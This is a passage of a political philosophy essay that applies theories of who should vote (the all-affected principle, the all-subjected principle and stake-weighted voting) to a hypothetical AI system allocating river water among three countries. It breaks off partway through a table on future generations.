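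Fung doesn't think influence has to mean voting. In his example, workers can influence their wages by bargaining with their employer or by voting for politicians who set a minimum wage. They can also have influence without doing anything, if generous welfare payments let them leave a bad job or if local norms favour decent pay. C's farmers might negotiate with the river authority or elect a government that does. A reserve supply would also help, since A and B could no longer use C's need for water to get their way.

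This makes the principle much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A reserve supply would improve C's bargaining position without giving anyone in C a say in the allocator's mandate. Fung himself says that any institutional version of the principle must leave substantial room for active influence. Authorization requires an act, so passive influence can't be enough to authorize the allocator.

### A new electorate every hour

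Even with a clear threshold, different decisions affect different people. Whelan objected in 1983 that the all-affected principle would therefore require a different set of voters for every decision, leaving nobody with a settled group of fellow citizens. The political theorist Sarah Song takes this instability as one reason to keep the demos within the state. Neighbours might also live under different rules because they belonged to different electorates, and an electorate that voted only once could hardly hold anyone to account for the results.

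Fung pleads "guilty as charged" to Whelan's objection, but replies that people already have many overlapping memberships. They vote in national elections, sit on school councils and join unions, each of which covers a different group. Dahl noted in 1970 that the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 distinct political entities and that the citizens of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under eleven layers of government. Fung ties membership to organizations, so membership changes only when the pattern of an organization's effects changes.

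That reply is convincing for school boards, which meet a few times a year. An allocator that reset 5,000 gates every hour would make nearly 44 million settings a year, and each could help and harm a slightly different set of people. Nobody could list the voters for each setting, let alone hold the votes.

A better answer is that people would authorize the mandate rather than each allocation. The relevant people are then those the mandate could affect during its term. A person has a stake if some allocation the mandate permits would leave them better or worse off than another permitted allocation, or than having no allocator. The group of people with a stake can stay the same for years, even though the gates move every hour. Fung's test or Gould's could then exclude those whose stakes are too small.

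Counting everyone affected by the whole mandate, rather than by each decision, also includes people harmed by many small decisions. Suppose the allocator cuts a village's water supply by 0.1 per cent 200 times in succession. No single cut would pass any sensible threshold for a serious effect, but together they take about 18 per cent of the village's water. If the village had a say only in decisions that seriously affected it, it would have no say in any of these cuts.

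The drawback is that a vague mandate can bring back Goodin's expanding electorate. If A and B authorize the allocator to manage "water, energy and food as needed", it could affect almost anyone who buys food, so a very large number of people would have some claim to vote. If they authorize it to divide the main channel among three countries for five years, with fixed limits on how fast it may shift water between crops, far fewer people would have a claim. A and B can therefore choose a broad mandate that needs many people's approval or a narrow one that needs fewer. They shouldn't be able to reduce the number by leaving C out of the text, since C would still get only the water that A and B left.

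Voters would also be approving behaviour that nobody can fully predict, because no mandate could describe everything a trained system will do with the river. Fung and Gray suggest that the all-affected principle can serve a modest role as a "democratic tripwire", which alerts people to harms that the victims had no power to prevent. The allocator's records could help reveal such harms. If they showed in the second year that the new flows had cut the catch of fishing towns in a fourth country by a third, those towns would have a claim to be heard that nobody foresaw when the mandate went to a vote. The mandate would need to specify in advance whether such a claim could change the flows at once or only after the five years were up.

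## Who is subject to a system that allocates goods?

A system that allocates goods can make pasta more expensive for a foreign shopper without telling her to do anything. Supporters of the all-affected principle have to explain why such a small effect doesn't entitle her to a vote. The all-subjected principle avoids this problem because it gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces.

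Robert Dahl came to accept a version of this principle. In 1979 he wrote that every person subject to a government and its laws has an unqualified right to belong to the demos, and in 1989 he made exceptions for people passing through and people incapable of caring for themselves. His Latin American friend, who joked about voting in US elections, would have no claim to a vote under this principle, because American politics affected the friend's country without obliging its people to obey American law.

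The idea behind the principle goes back to Rousseau and Kant, who held that free people give laws to themselves. The principle can also be used to exclude people. In 1830 the English radical William Cobbett argued that the insane should not vote because the law demands no duty from them. Most of the principle's appeal, though, comes from its apparent fit with existing electorates. People who live in Sweden, for example, must obey Swedish law, and most of them can vote there. In a working paper in Bowman's collection, Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius call this apparent fit an important source of the principle's support but argue that the fit is poor.

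### Guards at the border

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), the philosopher Arash Abizadeh applies the principle to border controls. If a state must justify its coercion democratically to everyone it coerces, then foreigners are also owed a say in its border controls, because border guards use force, or the threat of it, against them. Abizadeh concludes that no democracy has a right to control its borders unilaterally. The usual view is that a state owes this justification only to its own members, who may admit or refuse foreigners as they like.

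David Miller replied that border controls prevent people from doing something but do not coerce them, because a guard who turns a traveller back closes off only one option. Abizadeh answered him in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* has since objected that a state owes democratic legitimation only to people subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely.

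A traveller refused entry at an airport probably fails that test, but a village in country C with only one river would pass it if the allocator's treatment of the village counts as coercion. Miller's distinction also seems weaker in the village's case, because closing off one option matters more when there are no others.

### Self-government and the nature of law

Vuko Andrić, also writing in Bowman's collection, defends the principle with a deductive argument. He starts from the platitude that democracy is self-government. A group governs itself only if the people who make its decisions are exactly the people over whom it makes them. In a democracy, every member of the deciding group has an equal right to take part. A person should therefore have a right to take part in a decision if and only if the group is deciding over that person.

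The argument leads to the all-affected principle if "deciding over" someone means affecting their interests, and to the all-subjected principle if it means binding or coercing them. Andrić thinks the second meaning is much closer to what we mean by governing a person.

He tests this on cases. Suppose a country decides whether to subsidize its metal industry or its timber industry, and its neighbours have a massive economic interest in the choice. Or suppose it demolishes an old church that foreign pilgrims hold holy, to build housing. Most people would probably call these the country's own decisions, which favours the all-subjected principle. But the country might also wage war on its neighbour, or build heavy industry where the wind carries the pollution across the border. In those cases it seems wrong to exclude the neighbours from the decision, even though the country has passed no law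 that binds them.

Andrić replies by supposing that the neighbours have votes but are too few to win, and the war or the pollution goes ahead. It is still wrong, so the wrong can't consist in denying them a vote. A defender of the all-subjected principle can condemn the war on other grounds, such as rights.

This shows that a vote wouldn't be enough to protect the neighbours, but they may still have been owed one. A majority can also pass a vicious law against a minority that lives under it and votes on it, and nobody infers that the minority had no claim to vote. If A and B dried up C's river, they might wrong C both by taking the water and by denying C a say in the decision.

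Ludvig Beckman's defence, in the same collection, depends on what counts as law. He counts something as law when it is a rule of conduct, when further rules govern how people make and change it, and when some body has the authority to settle what it requires. Orders backed by threats are not enough, since a highway robber would then be making law for his victims. A rule can also be law without a punishment for breaking it. Members of parliament, for example, have a legal duty to follow the legislative procedure, though they typically face no prosecution if they don't.

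By this test, housing associations, sports clubs and corporations all make law, and a pirate crew might too. Table manners are not law, because nobody enacts them, but they could become law among dinner guests who adopted a procedure for deciding on them and named someone to settle disputes. A river authority set up by A and B could therefore have subjects without being a state. Beckman also insists that orders and directives, such as "Close your pump now", are not rules. A rule, such as "Nobody may pump more than the posted quota", covers hypothetical situations as well as the one at hand.

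### Who is subject to a conscription law?

Andrić leaves open whether being subject means being bound, being coerced or something else. In *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, Andrić (2020) notes that the literature contains many formulations. Goodin and Arrhenius try to find the best one. They first propose that you are subject to a law if you would be liable to prosecution for breaking it, where "liable" means legally answerable, however unlikely prosecution is. They then widen the definition to include laws that give people powers, such as the law on making a will. On this wider definition, you are subject to any law that would apply to you if you broke it or used it.

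Most laws contain conditions, and the conditions cause trouble. The US conscription law of 1917 required men aged 21 to 30 to register, and implicitly it covered only men living in the United States. We can read such a condition in two ways. On the narrow reading, it picks out who has the duty:

if *x* meets the condition, then *x* has a duty to register.

On the wide reading, everyone has a duty, and the condition is part of its content:

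every *x* has a duty to register if *x* meets the condition.

A 60-year-old woman in Peru has a duty under the wide reading, although she fulfills it without doing anything. The two readings require the same people to register but produce very different electorates.

Goodin and Arrhenius also consider a mixed reading, which treats the condition about territory narrowly and all the others widely. The table shows who would vote on the conscription law and on a British law that forbids driving with an unbelted child under 14 in the front seat.

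| Reading | Voters on US conscription | Voters on the British seat-belt law |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Men aged 21 to 30 living in the US | Drivers in the UK with a child under 14 in the front seat |
| Wide | Everyone in the world | Everyone in the world |
| Mixed | Everyone living in the US | Everyone in the UK |

The only evident reason to adopt the mixed reading is that it comes closest to existing practice. Goodin and Arrhenius object that this is circular, because the principle was supposed to explain why existing electorates are roughly right, but its defenders use those electorates to decide what the principle means. The fit is also imperfect, since the mixed reading would require giving the vote to resident foreigners and, strictly applied, to tourists.

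The narrow reading also has the odd result that only polluters would vote on a law against polluting rivers, because only they would be subject to it. The people who drink the water would have no say. The mixed reading lets the drinkers vote, but for the wrong reason. It includes them because they might someday pollute the river themselves, rather than because pollution poisons their water.

### Laws that reach foreigners

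Some laws have no territorial condition. Any state's courts may try a pirate, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists. If being subject means being legally answerable, the whole world should vote on such laws. Goodin argues this in his 2016 article *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide*, and contends that the principle would greatly enlarge the electorate because states pass many such laws. He reports that people who invoke the principle to keep foreigners from voting tend to back away from it when he points this out.

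Goodin and Arrhenius think it is presumptuous for a state to claim to bind people on the other side of the world, over whom it has no authority, and doubly so to do it without letting them vote. One could argue that these people need no vote because the law only purports to bind them, but Goodin and Arrhenius think the state's lack of authority makes excluding them worse.

Miller has suggested that outsiders should have a presumptive claim to vote once a state applies a significant portion of its laws to them. But laws are hard to count, because one long act can impose the same duties as ten short ones. And a few laws can matter more than all the rest. C's farmers might be subject to only one of the thousands of rules made by A and B, yet that rule could determine whether they have a crop. If we call them significantly subject because the rule matters so much to them, we are measuring how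 much it affects them.

A state can also go to war or leave a treaty without passing a law. People seem entitled to democratic control over those decisions too, although the decisions themselves may not require them to do anything. For such reasons, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that being subjected is best understood as one way of being affected, and that the all-affected principle has to supplement the all-subjected principle.

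Part of this criticism assumes that the principle should match today's electorates. Abizadeh doesn't want it to, and Beckman would extend democratic claims well beyond the state, so neither need object to larger electorates. But both still have to address decisions that change people's lives without giving them any rule to follow, and an allocator's decisions may be of this kind.

### Three ways to leave C with 15 units

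None of these papers discusses an AI allocator, so the following example applies their accounts to one. Suppose users in C want 20 units of water in a dry year, and the allocator's plan gives them 15. The allocator could carry out this plan in three ways.

With quotas, 20 units flow into C, and the allocator assigns each user a limit so that the limits add up to 15. The river authority fines anyone who exceeds their limit. As sole supplier, the allocator closes the upstream gates further so that only 15 units reach C. With prices, it sells water at metered outlets in C and raises the price until people buy only 15 units.

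The table shows who in C is subject in each case, depending on whether subjection means being under a command, being exposed to coercion, or being under law as Beckman understands it. It uses the narrow reading, so it includes only people who would themselves have a duty.

| Design | Command | Coercion | Beckman's account of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas with penalties | Everyone with a quota | Everyone with a quota whom the authority can punish | Everyone with a quota, even if nobody can punish them |
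| Sole supplier that delivers less | Nobody | Nobody, unless A and B use the threat of cuts to get their way | Nobody |
| Prices that people may refuse | People who buy, since they must pay | People who buy and could face enforcement for not paying | People who buy, if the terms of sale belong to the authority's system of rules |

Quotas are the easiest case. The allocator sends users in C a limit on what they may take, and the authority fines them for exceeding it. If the authority could not collect fines in C, it would no longer coerce the users, but it would still command them. The users would also be under law in Beckman's sense, as long as the mandate set out how to change the quotas and someone could settle disputes about them. If the allocator sent the quota to C's government instead, the quota would bind the government, and the users would have duties only under whatever law their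 own parliament passed to meet it.

The narrow reading still leaves out a family that drinks from a neighbour's irrigation ditch and has no quota of its own. The mixed reading would include the family, and everyone else in C, if the mandate claimed jurisdiction over C.

When an allocator charges prices, a buyer takes on duties by buying. Similarly, in an example from Goodin and Arrhenius, an Australian author who signs a contract with a British publisher becomes subject to English law for that contract. A person who finds the price too high and walks away takes on no duties. If the allocator sells the only drinking water within reach, though, refusing the price may mean leaving home. One could call that coercion, but a high price is not obviously a threat, and duress in law usually requires one. The poorest family in the village, which can't afford to buy, would then be the only household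 not subject to the allocator.

### Ruling through the gates

When the allocator is the sole supplier, nobody in C is subject to it on any of the three accounts. It gives C no order that anyone could disobey. It may operate under elaborate rules, with procedures for changing them and a tribunal to interpret them, but those rules govern the gates in A and B, and only the allocator has instructions about C's water.

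This design choice could decide the vote. Suppose the mandate uses quotas and claims jurisdiction over C. On the mixed reading, C's voters belong to the electorate, and the allocator loses the basin-wide vote. If A and B redraft the mandate so that the allocator works only through the gates, C's voters are excluded and the allocator wins, even though C gets 15 units under either mandate.

The design that gives C no claim also leaves C's people fewer ways to resist. Under quotas, a desperate farmer could take an extra share and pay the fine, or a whole district could refuse to comply and dare the authority to punish it, but neither could take water held back by a closed gate 900 kilometres upstream.

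Human governments can also rule by controlling supply, but they usually need people to carry out their orders. A ministry that wants less water to reach C must tell its engineers to close the gates, and the engineers can refuse or leak the plan. An allocator connected to the gates can close them itself. The laboratory planner trained at Google DeepMind also acted only by controlling supply.

A small change to the design could make some people in C subject to the system again. Suppose the allocator let them apply for extra water and appeal against a refusal. That would give them a legal power, so on Goodin and Arrhenius's wider definition they would be subject to the rules that created it. But A and B could then remove C's claim to a vote by abolishing the right to appeal. Goodin and Arrhenius also suggest that laws which only confer powers may not need to count, since people have less reason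 to object to being given a power without a vote. In that case, the right to appeal would not give C's people a claim to a vote.

One alternative is to look for power rather than commands. *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) argues that democratic theory should be concerned with social power, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't because of beliefs that people share. Coercion is only one way to exercise it. If farmers in C give up rice for millet because of the allocator's releases, someone has certainly changed what they do, but it is less clear that shared beliefs caused the change, because a closed gate stops water whatever anyone believes. The definition fits better if the relevant belief is that A and B are entitled to control the gates. Either way, the chapter uses social power to revise the all-affected principle, not to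 defend the all-subjected principle.

### The law behind the gate

A defender of the all-subjected principle can reply that rules already bind C's people. Police in A would arrest a villager from C who travelled upstream and opened a gate, and if she took water from a metered outlet without paying, that would be theft. The gates and meters keep water from her partly because enforced rules of property and access forbid her to interfere with them. Most people in C will never try to interfere, but Abizadeh counts foreigners as subject to a country's border controls even though most of them never try to cross its border.

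This is a good reply because it identifies a real difference between the allocator and a drought. In a drought, nobody would arrest the villager for taking water she found. The reply also prevents A and B from escaping the principle simply by replacing orders with locks.

The reply works best, however, where A and B enforce the rules themselves. If C's police guard the meters under C's theft law, the law that binds the villager comes from a parliament she can already vote for.

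Being subject to a rule also gives a person a claim to a say in that rule. The rule that binds the villager is "keep away from the gates", but she wants a say in how much water they let through. The defender can answer that the two belong to one scheme, since keeping people away from the gates enforces the allocation. That seems right, and it resembles the proposal to ask whether someone is subject to a legal system as a whole rather than to each of its laws.

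The harder problem is that a rule against tampering with the gates applies to everyone. It binds a hiker from Norway as much as a villager from C, and on the wide reading it binds people who will never go near the river. If being bound entitles someone to help write the allocator's mandate, the hiker has the same claim as the villager, and so does most of humanity. The defender could give a vote only to people for whom the rule makes a serious difference, which would exclude the hiker and include the villager. But the rule makes a serious difference to the villager because she needs the water, so her vote would depend on how the allocation affects her and not only on her being bound by the rule.

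## Should people with more at stake have more votes?

A rule against touching the gates binds both the hiker from Norway and the villager in C, but only the villager's life changes when the gates move. An electorate could include both and give the villager far more votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defended this idea in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), arguing that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes", where a stake is the difference the decision makes to a person's interests.

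A referendum in Stockholm shows why someone might want to give more votes to people with more at stake. In 2006 the city voted on whether to keep a congestion charge on drivers, and about 53 per cent said yes. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen 2013) reports that people in the surrounding municipalities drove into the city too, so 14 of the 25 held votes of their own, and about 60 per cent of those voters said no. Counted together, the ballots were about 52.5 per cent against the charge. Under a rule of proportional influence, nobody would have had to choose between the two electorates, because a daily commuter would have had many votes, an occasional visitor a few, and a Parisian none.

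Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes softens the all-affected principle, which otherwise needs a threshold. Under Fung's test or Gould's, a person whose stake falls just short of the threshold gets no say. With proportional votes, distant people have a say, but a smaller one. The shopper abroad who pays slightly more for pasta would have a tiny fraction of a vote.

When votes are weighted by stake, many people with tiny stakes can change the result. The basin rejected the allocator by 54 million votes to 46 million. Suppose a billion shoppers expect the allocator to make pasta cheaper, and each has a hundredth of the stake of a voter in the basin. Together their votes count as 10 million, and the allocator wins by 56 million to 54 million.

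Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that unequal votes are nothing new, because every election so far has used unequal weights. Most elections give equal weight to insiders and zero weight to everyone else, as when a town decides local matters in which the rest of the country has little at stake. Some also weight insiders unequally. Shareholders, for example, commonly vote in proportion to their shares. By this description, A and B's agreement already weights votes by nationality and gives C's people zero weight.

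### Why weighted votes pick the larger total

Berndt Rasmussen describes a weighted majority rule, under which each person gets votes in proportion to their stake and the option with more votes wins. She illustrates it with three friends deciding whether to eat out. Abby and Beth would slightly prefer a restaurant. Charlie is nearly broke and couldn't afford enough to eat there, so her stake is three times as large as either of theirs. If each friend has one vote, they go out by two votes to one, but if votes are weighted by stake, they stay in by three to two.

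Suppose we could measure Abby, Beth and Charlie's wellbeing in units. Abby and Beth would each be at 11 if all three went out and 10 if they stayed in, while Charlie would be at 4 if they went out and 7 if they stayed in. The totals are 26 for going out and 27 for staying in. If each person has one vote per unit at stake, staying in wins by three votes to two, the same margin as between the totals.

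This is no coincidence. Let *Wᵢ*(*x*) be the wellbeing of person *i* under option *x*, and *Wᵢ*(*y*) their wellbeing under option *y*. The number of votes that person *i* gets is the size of the gap between the two, ignoring its sign:

votes of person *i* = |*Wᵢ*(*x*) − *Wᵢ*(*y*)|

Everyone votes for the option that is better for them. Option *x* therefore receives the gaps of all the people who would gain from it, and option *y* receives the gaps of all the people who would lose from *x*. So *x* wins if

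total gains from choosing *x* over *y* > total losses from choosing *x* over *y*

Subtracting the losses from both sides gives

sum over everyone of [*Wᵢ*(*x*) − *Wᵢ*(*y*)] > 0

which is the same as

sum of all *Wᵢ*(*x*) > sum of all *Wᵢ*(*y*)

The option with the greater total wellbeing wins. Anyone who is equally well off under both options doesn't affect the result.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version that can favour the badly off. They apply a function *f* to each person's wellbeing, which rises more slowly the better off someone is, and give each person votes equal to the difference in *f* between the two outcomes. If *f* is the square root, a villager who would fall from 9 units to 4 gets 1 vote, because the roots are 3 and 2. A rich farmer who would rise from 100 to 105 gets about 0.25. Both have 5 units at stake, but the villager gets about four times as many votes.

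Weighted votes also help when a group decides several things at once. Berndt Rasmussen imagines a pub whose customers vote on which sport to show, whether to charge for entry and whether to allow smoking. On each issue, a different third of the customers care desperately and the other two thirds mildly prefer the opposite. With equal votes, each third gets its way on the two issues it barely cares about but loses on the one that matters most to it, so nobody comes. If that issue is worth 5 units to a customer and the others 1 each, every customer gains 2 and loses 5. With weighted votes, the third that cares most would win each issue by 5 to 2. An allocator's mandate with separate clauses on irrigation, fishing and drinking water could go wrong in the same way.

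### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that people vote for what is actually better for them. Berndt Rasmussen shows that this assumption can be loosened somewhat. The result still holds if people vote for the common good instead of their own, and in a large electorate it can hold, under certain conditions, if voters are only somewhat better than chance at judging the options. Her argument draws on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if each member is right slightly more often than not and their errors are independent. But voters on the river might all get their forecasts from the same source, possibly the allocator itself, and one mistake could then mislead millions of them in the same direction.

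The proof also works only if stakes can be compared between people. Someone has to be able to say, for example, that a farmer in C who loses her rice crop loses twice as much as a factory worker in A who loses his night shift. Knowing that each would rather avoid the loss isn't enough. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense. People constantly make rough ones, as Abby and Beth would if they noticed that Charlie couldn't afford dinner, but a rough comparison may not be enough when the vote is close.

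With these assumptions, the rule ranks options as utilitarianism does. In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius derives this result using a scale of wellbeing that is the same for everyone and on which one amount can be twice another, and he extends it to future people. Utilitarians will welcome the result, but the rule is open to the standard objection to utilitarianism, that many small gains can outweigh the ruin of a few people. Suppose an allocation gives 1 unit to each of B's 30 million voters and takes 200 units from each of 100,000 villagers in C. The villagers have 20 million votes and lose to B's 30 million. Transforming wellbeing by *f* would raise the villagers' weight, but a large enough group with small gains could still outvote them.

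### The river-basin ballots, weighted

In the basin, the yes side leads by 2 million voters in A and 6 million in B, and trails by 16 million in C. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the stakes of a typical voter in each country, the allocator's lead in millions of weighted votes is

2*a* + 6*b* − 16*c*

With equal stakes, this comes to minus 8. The table adds two cases in which one country's voters have three times the stake of everyone else.

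| Stakes | Yes (millions) | No (millions) | Allocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all three countries | 46 | 54 | Rejected |
| Three times as large in C | 50 | 90 | Rejected |
| Three times as large in B | 82 | 78 | Approved |

If C's stakes are tripled, the basin still rejects the allocator, by a much wider margin. If B's are tripled instead, the allocator wins, even though no voter has changed their mind. The result changes when B's voters have about 2.33 times the stake of the others. If an official estimates the ratio at 2.2, the allocator loses, but if a colleague with slightly different crop data estimates it at 2.5, the allocator wins. The result also depends on C's stakes. Even if B's stakes are three times A's, the allocator loses when C's are more than 1.25 times A's.

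Assigning everyone in a country the same stake is also crude. A dentist in C's capital with a private well may depend less on the river than a shepherd in A. Measuring the stakes of 100 million people individually would be fairer, but it would multiply the number of judgments that someone could get wrong or manipulate.

### Who measures the stakes?

If votes are weighted by stakes, whoever measures the stakes can decide the outcome. In her paper in Bowman's collection, Berndt Rasmussen concedes that the result is relevant only to a highly idealized setting in which a planner assesses everyone's stakes correctly and assigns the votes. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) note that wheelchair ramps and public transport matter far more to the people who rely on them than to most voters, and argue that real elections can lose a lot of welfare by ignoring such differences. Their remedy has a similar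 limit, because it assumes that the voting rule can draw on at least approximate knowledge of people's stakes.

None of these authors discusses an AI allocator, but one might be the best-informed candidate for the planner's job, because it would have records of what each district draws from the river, what it grows and how its harvests respond to a dry month. The work would also suit a computer because it requires so many weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that stakes must be measured separately for each pair of options, since someone may care a great deal about the choice between two schedules and not at all about another pair. Ten schedules make 45 pairs, so 100 million voters would need 4.5 billion weights.

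But the vote is about whether the allocator should have power, so the allocator would be setting the weights in its own election. It could bias them without anyone intending it. Suppose its designers trained it to infer what people want from what they buy, and households in C spend 40 per cent as much on water as households elsewhere because they are poorer. If the allocator measures stakes by spending, C's voters get a weight of 0.4 and the allocator wins by 44.8 million to 43.2 million. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject monetary measures. They understand stakes in terms of human flourishing and would take the measure from a theory of social justice. Somebody must then choose the theory, and A and C may well want different ones.

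If the allocator can calculate how well off everyone would be under each schedule, it is also unclear why anyone should vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know how much someone has at stake without knowing which option they would choose. Families beside a proposed dam plainly have a lot at stake, but some want the construction jobs and others fear for their homes. This reply works well when stakes are judged from rough signs, such as how close people live to the river. It is weaker against a system that calculates stakes as the difference in a person's estimated wellbeing between the two options, because such a system already has an estimate of which option is better for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could still say that voting respects people's authority over their own lives, but that reason for holding a vote does not depend on the vote finding the best option.

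Voters could instead reveal their own stakes. Berndt Rasmussen describes a proposal by the economist Alessandra Casella, under which each person gets one vote per decision and may save it for a later one. If C's people sat out two votes on matters they didn't care about, they could cast three votes each on the allocator. If everyone else cast one, the result would be the 50 million to 90 million in the table, and nobody would have to measure anyone's stake. But saved votes show only how a person's stake in one decision compares with the same person's stake in another. A villager who finds every water decision urgent has no spare votes to save, while a rich farmer with a mild interest in one decision can save up for it.

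Another proposal, by David Heyd and Uzi Segal, has everyone first assign a weight to each prospective voter and then counts each vote at its average weight. The voters then set the weights instead of the planner, but the first stage needs an electorate of its own. If the 80 million voters in A and B gave C's people a weight of 0.25, and the 20 million in C gave themselves a weight of 1, C's average would be 0.4 and the allocator would win. If only A and B took part in the first stage, C's average would fall to 0.25.

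Public rules of thumb look safer to me than any of these. Before the vote, A, B and C could agree that households getting most of their drinking water from the river count for more than others. Anyone could check which households qualify. The rule would ignore much of the allocator's information, and people would argue about the categories, but a vote won by a large margin would probably stand despite those arguments.

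### Equal votes and equal standing

Many people will object to giving those with more at stake more votes, even before asking how stakes would be measured. One person, one vote expresses the idea that nobody ranks above anybody else, and giving one person three times as many votes as a neighbour seems to contradict it. John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is offensive for this reason.

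Brighouse and Fleurbaey also reject Mill's case for giving educated people more votes. Expertise, they argue, gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, and experts can use their knowledge to persuade. But they think equal respect supports votes in proportion to stakes, because when stakes differ greatly, equal votes let people who hardly care control those who care most. When stakes are roughly the same, as they may be in a national election, everyone gets roughly the same number of votes under a proportional rule. Berndt Rasmussen adds that her rule keeps a kind of equality, since each unit of stake has the same weight whoever holds it.

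Berndt Rasmussen also offers low-stake voters a reason to accept the weighted majority rule. Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that simple majority rule is the best choice for someone who wants to get their way as often as possible and doesn't know what decisions lie ahead. Berndt Rasmussen changes the aim to getting one's way when it matters most, which makes the weighted majority rule the best choice. People in A could reasonably answer that they do know something about the decisions ahead, because they live upstream and always will.

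There is some evidence that people favor giving more votes to those with more at stake. In an experiment Berndt Rasmussen reports, participants ranked voting schemes for an imaginary city deciding whether to allow a construction project. Some residents lived nearer the site or stood to gain or lose more on their flats, and participants preferred schemes that gave these residents more votes. But the researchers told participants what the stakes were, so participants didn't have to decide who had more at stake, which A, B and C would dispute.

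I think the objection about standing is strongest when the weights become public. Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse to grade ordinary adults by moral competence, partly because a low grade would hurt. A low stake is less of an insult, since an office worker in A need not feel inferior when told that the July release hardly affects her. But if the weights favour the worst off, as the square-root version does, a large number of votes would mark a household as poor. Equal votes avoid this, and they don't require people to agree about whose loss is greater. The case for unequal votes is good when stakes differ as plainly as the villager's and the hiker's, and it gets weaker as the differences get smaller.

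### Stakes that should not count

A person can have a lot at stake in something that is none of their business. Arrhenius imagines being so disgusted by someone else's reading or sex life that his wellbeing suffers. Even so, it seems he should have no power over either. He concludes that a measure of wellbeing borrowed from a theory of justice may be the wrong one for deciding who gets a say.

Suppose millions of people in A think drinking is wicked and are truly distressed that C's farmers use the river's water to grow wine grapes. If distress counts as a stake, it gives them votes on C's crops. Brighouse and Fleurbaey partly avoid this result by saying that strong feelings alone don't justify extra power. Now suppose a religious community in B holds a festival at a pool that dries up if the allocator sends too much water elsewhere. Its members also care about something that nobody else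 values, but the loss falls on their own lives, and most people would want to count it. An allocator that measured only distress could not tell these two groups apart, so the mandate would have to list the kinds of interest that count.

### Vetoes, hearings and proposals

Votes are only one kind of influence. Arrhenius suggests that people might get a vote, a veto, a right to join the discussion, a right to put forward proposals, or some combination of these, depending on how a decision affects them. This is his answer to Nozick's example of four suitors who want to marry the same woman. She has a veto over whom she marries, and the suitors may send flowers and poems, which she can ignore.

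Nozick also asked whether Thidwick, the big-hearted moose of the children's story, must obey the animals living in his antlers if they vote against crossing a lake to better grazing. Arrhenius finds this less absurd than Nozick does. If the animals could think and vote, and the crossing would kill them but only give Thidwick better grazing, they should perhaps have a veto. C's position is a little like that of the animals.

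The river authority could sort people in this way. Villagers who drink from the river could veto any release that left their households short of water, which would protect the 100,000 people who had no protection under weighted voting. Farmers could have weighted votes on how to divide the rest. A fishing town in a fourth country could propose changes to the flows, and the pasta shopper could send in a comment. Somebody would still have to decide each person's group, but it is much easier to establish whether a family drinks from the river than whether its stake is 2.2 or 2.5.

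A hearing is the easiest of these to grant, but also the easiest to ignore. C's people could speak for as long as they liked, and the 80 million voters who gain from taking their water could still vote to take it. A veto, by contrast, can be too strong. If households in all three countries could block any schedule that left them short, somebody would block every schedule in a bad enough drought, and the mandate would have to specify who decides then.

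## Do future people and AI systems belong to the electorate?

Suppose A and B want the allocator to run the river for 80 years, because they plan a dam that should last that long. By the end of the mandate, nearly everyone in the basin will have lived under it since birth, and none of them will have been among the 100 million voters. The allocator's quotas will bind them, and if it drains an aquifer in year 60, it will affect everyone who needs to drink from it in year 61.

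The allocator would also affect which people are born. When it sends water to a new town, people move there, meet partners they would otherwise never have met, and have children who would otherwise not exist. People may also have more children when food and water are plentiful. So voters would be choosing between plans that lead to different people, and different numbers of people, living in the basin.

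### Guardians for people who do not yet exist

One objection to including future people, which Arrhenius attributes to the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, is that they cannot take part, so the all-affected principle would require something impossible. In a paper in Bowman's collection, Arrhenius replies that others could vote on their behalf, as they could for living people who cannot take part. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also favour trustees for future people, and at one point suggest that the whole electorate could play this role, though Arrhenius notes that they don't explain why it would be suitable. Electorates have a mixed record of providing for future people. According to *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, democracies do this better than autocracies in areas such as forest preservation and early childhood education, but they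 still tend to favour policies that pay off soon.

Arrhenius proposes a stricter form of representation, in which each possible future person has a "guardian angel" who votes for whichever option is best for that person and ignores everyone else. This is an idealization meant to show where perfect representation would lead, so he doesn't say who would appoint the angels.

A definition of democracy does not by itself show that anyone should appoint guardians to vote on behalf of future people. Suppose a decision is perfectly democratic when everyone's influence matches their stake. A duty to appoint guardians follows only if decisions ought to be as democratic as possible and voting by proxy brings them closer to that ideal. Someone could accept the definition but deny that proxies bring decisions closer to it, on the grounds that a proxy chosen by others gives future people no influence.

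If a future person will exist whichever plan wins, their guardian only has to compare two lives. If the person will exist under only one plan, the guardian needs to know whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Philosophers disagree about this, and the election would differ depending on which answer is used.

### From guardian votes to total utilitarianism

If existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, then a person who would exist under only one plan has a stake equal to their whole wellbeing under that plan. Wellbeing is measured on a scale where zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. The person's guardian votes for the plan if the life would be good for them and against it if the life would be bad.

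Arrhenius shows that the weighted majority rule still picks the option with the greater total wellbeing when guardians vote. A person who would exist under only one plan adds nothing to the other's total, so their guardian's votes match the difference they make to the totals. The rule therefore ranks plans as total utilitarianism does, by their total wellbeing. Adding people with good lives increases that total, just as improving existing lives does.

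The table gives an invented example covering the next few centuries in the basin. Under the small plan, everyone lives well. Under the large plan, people alive now are somewhat worse off, and the allocator supports a much larger future population whose lives are barely worth living.

| Group | Millions of people | Wellbeing, small plan | Wellbeing, large plan | Votes for small plan (millions) | Votes for large plan (millions) |
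|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present voters | 100 | 10 | 8 | 200 | 0 |
| Future people who exist only under the small plan | 100 | 10 | – | 1,000 | 0 |
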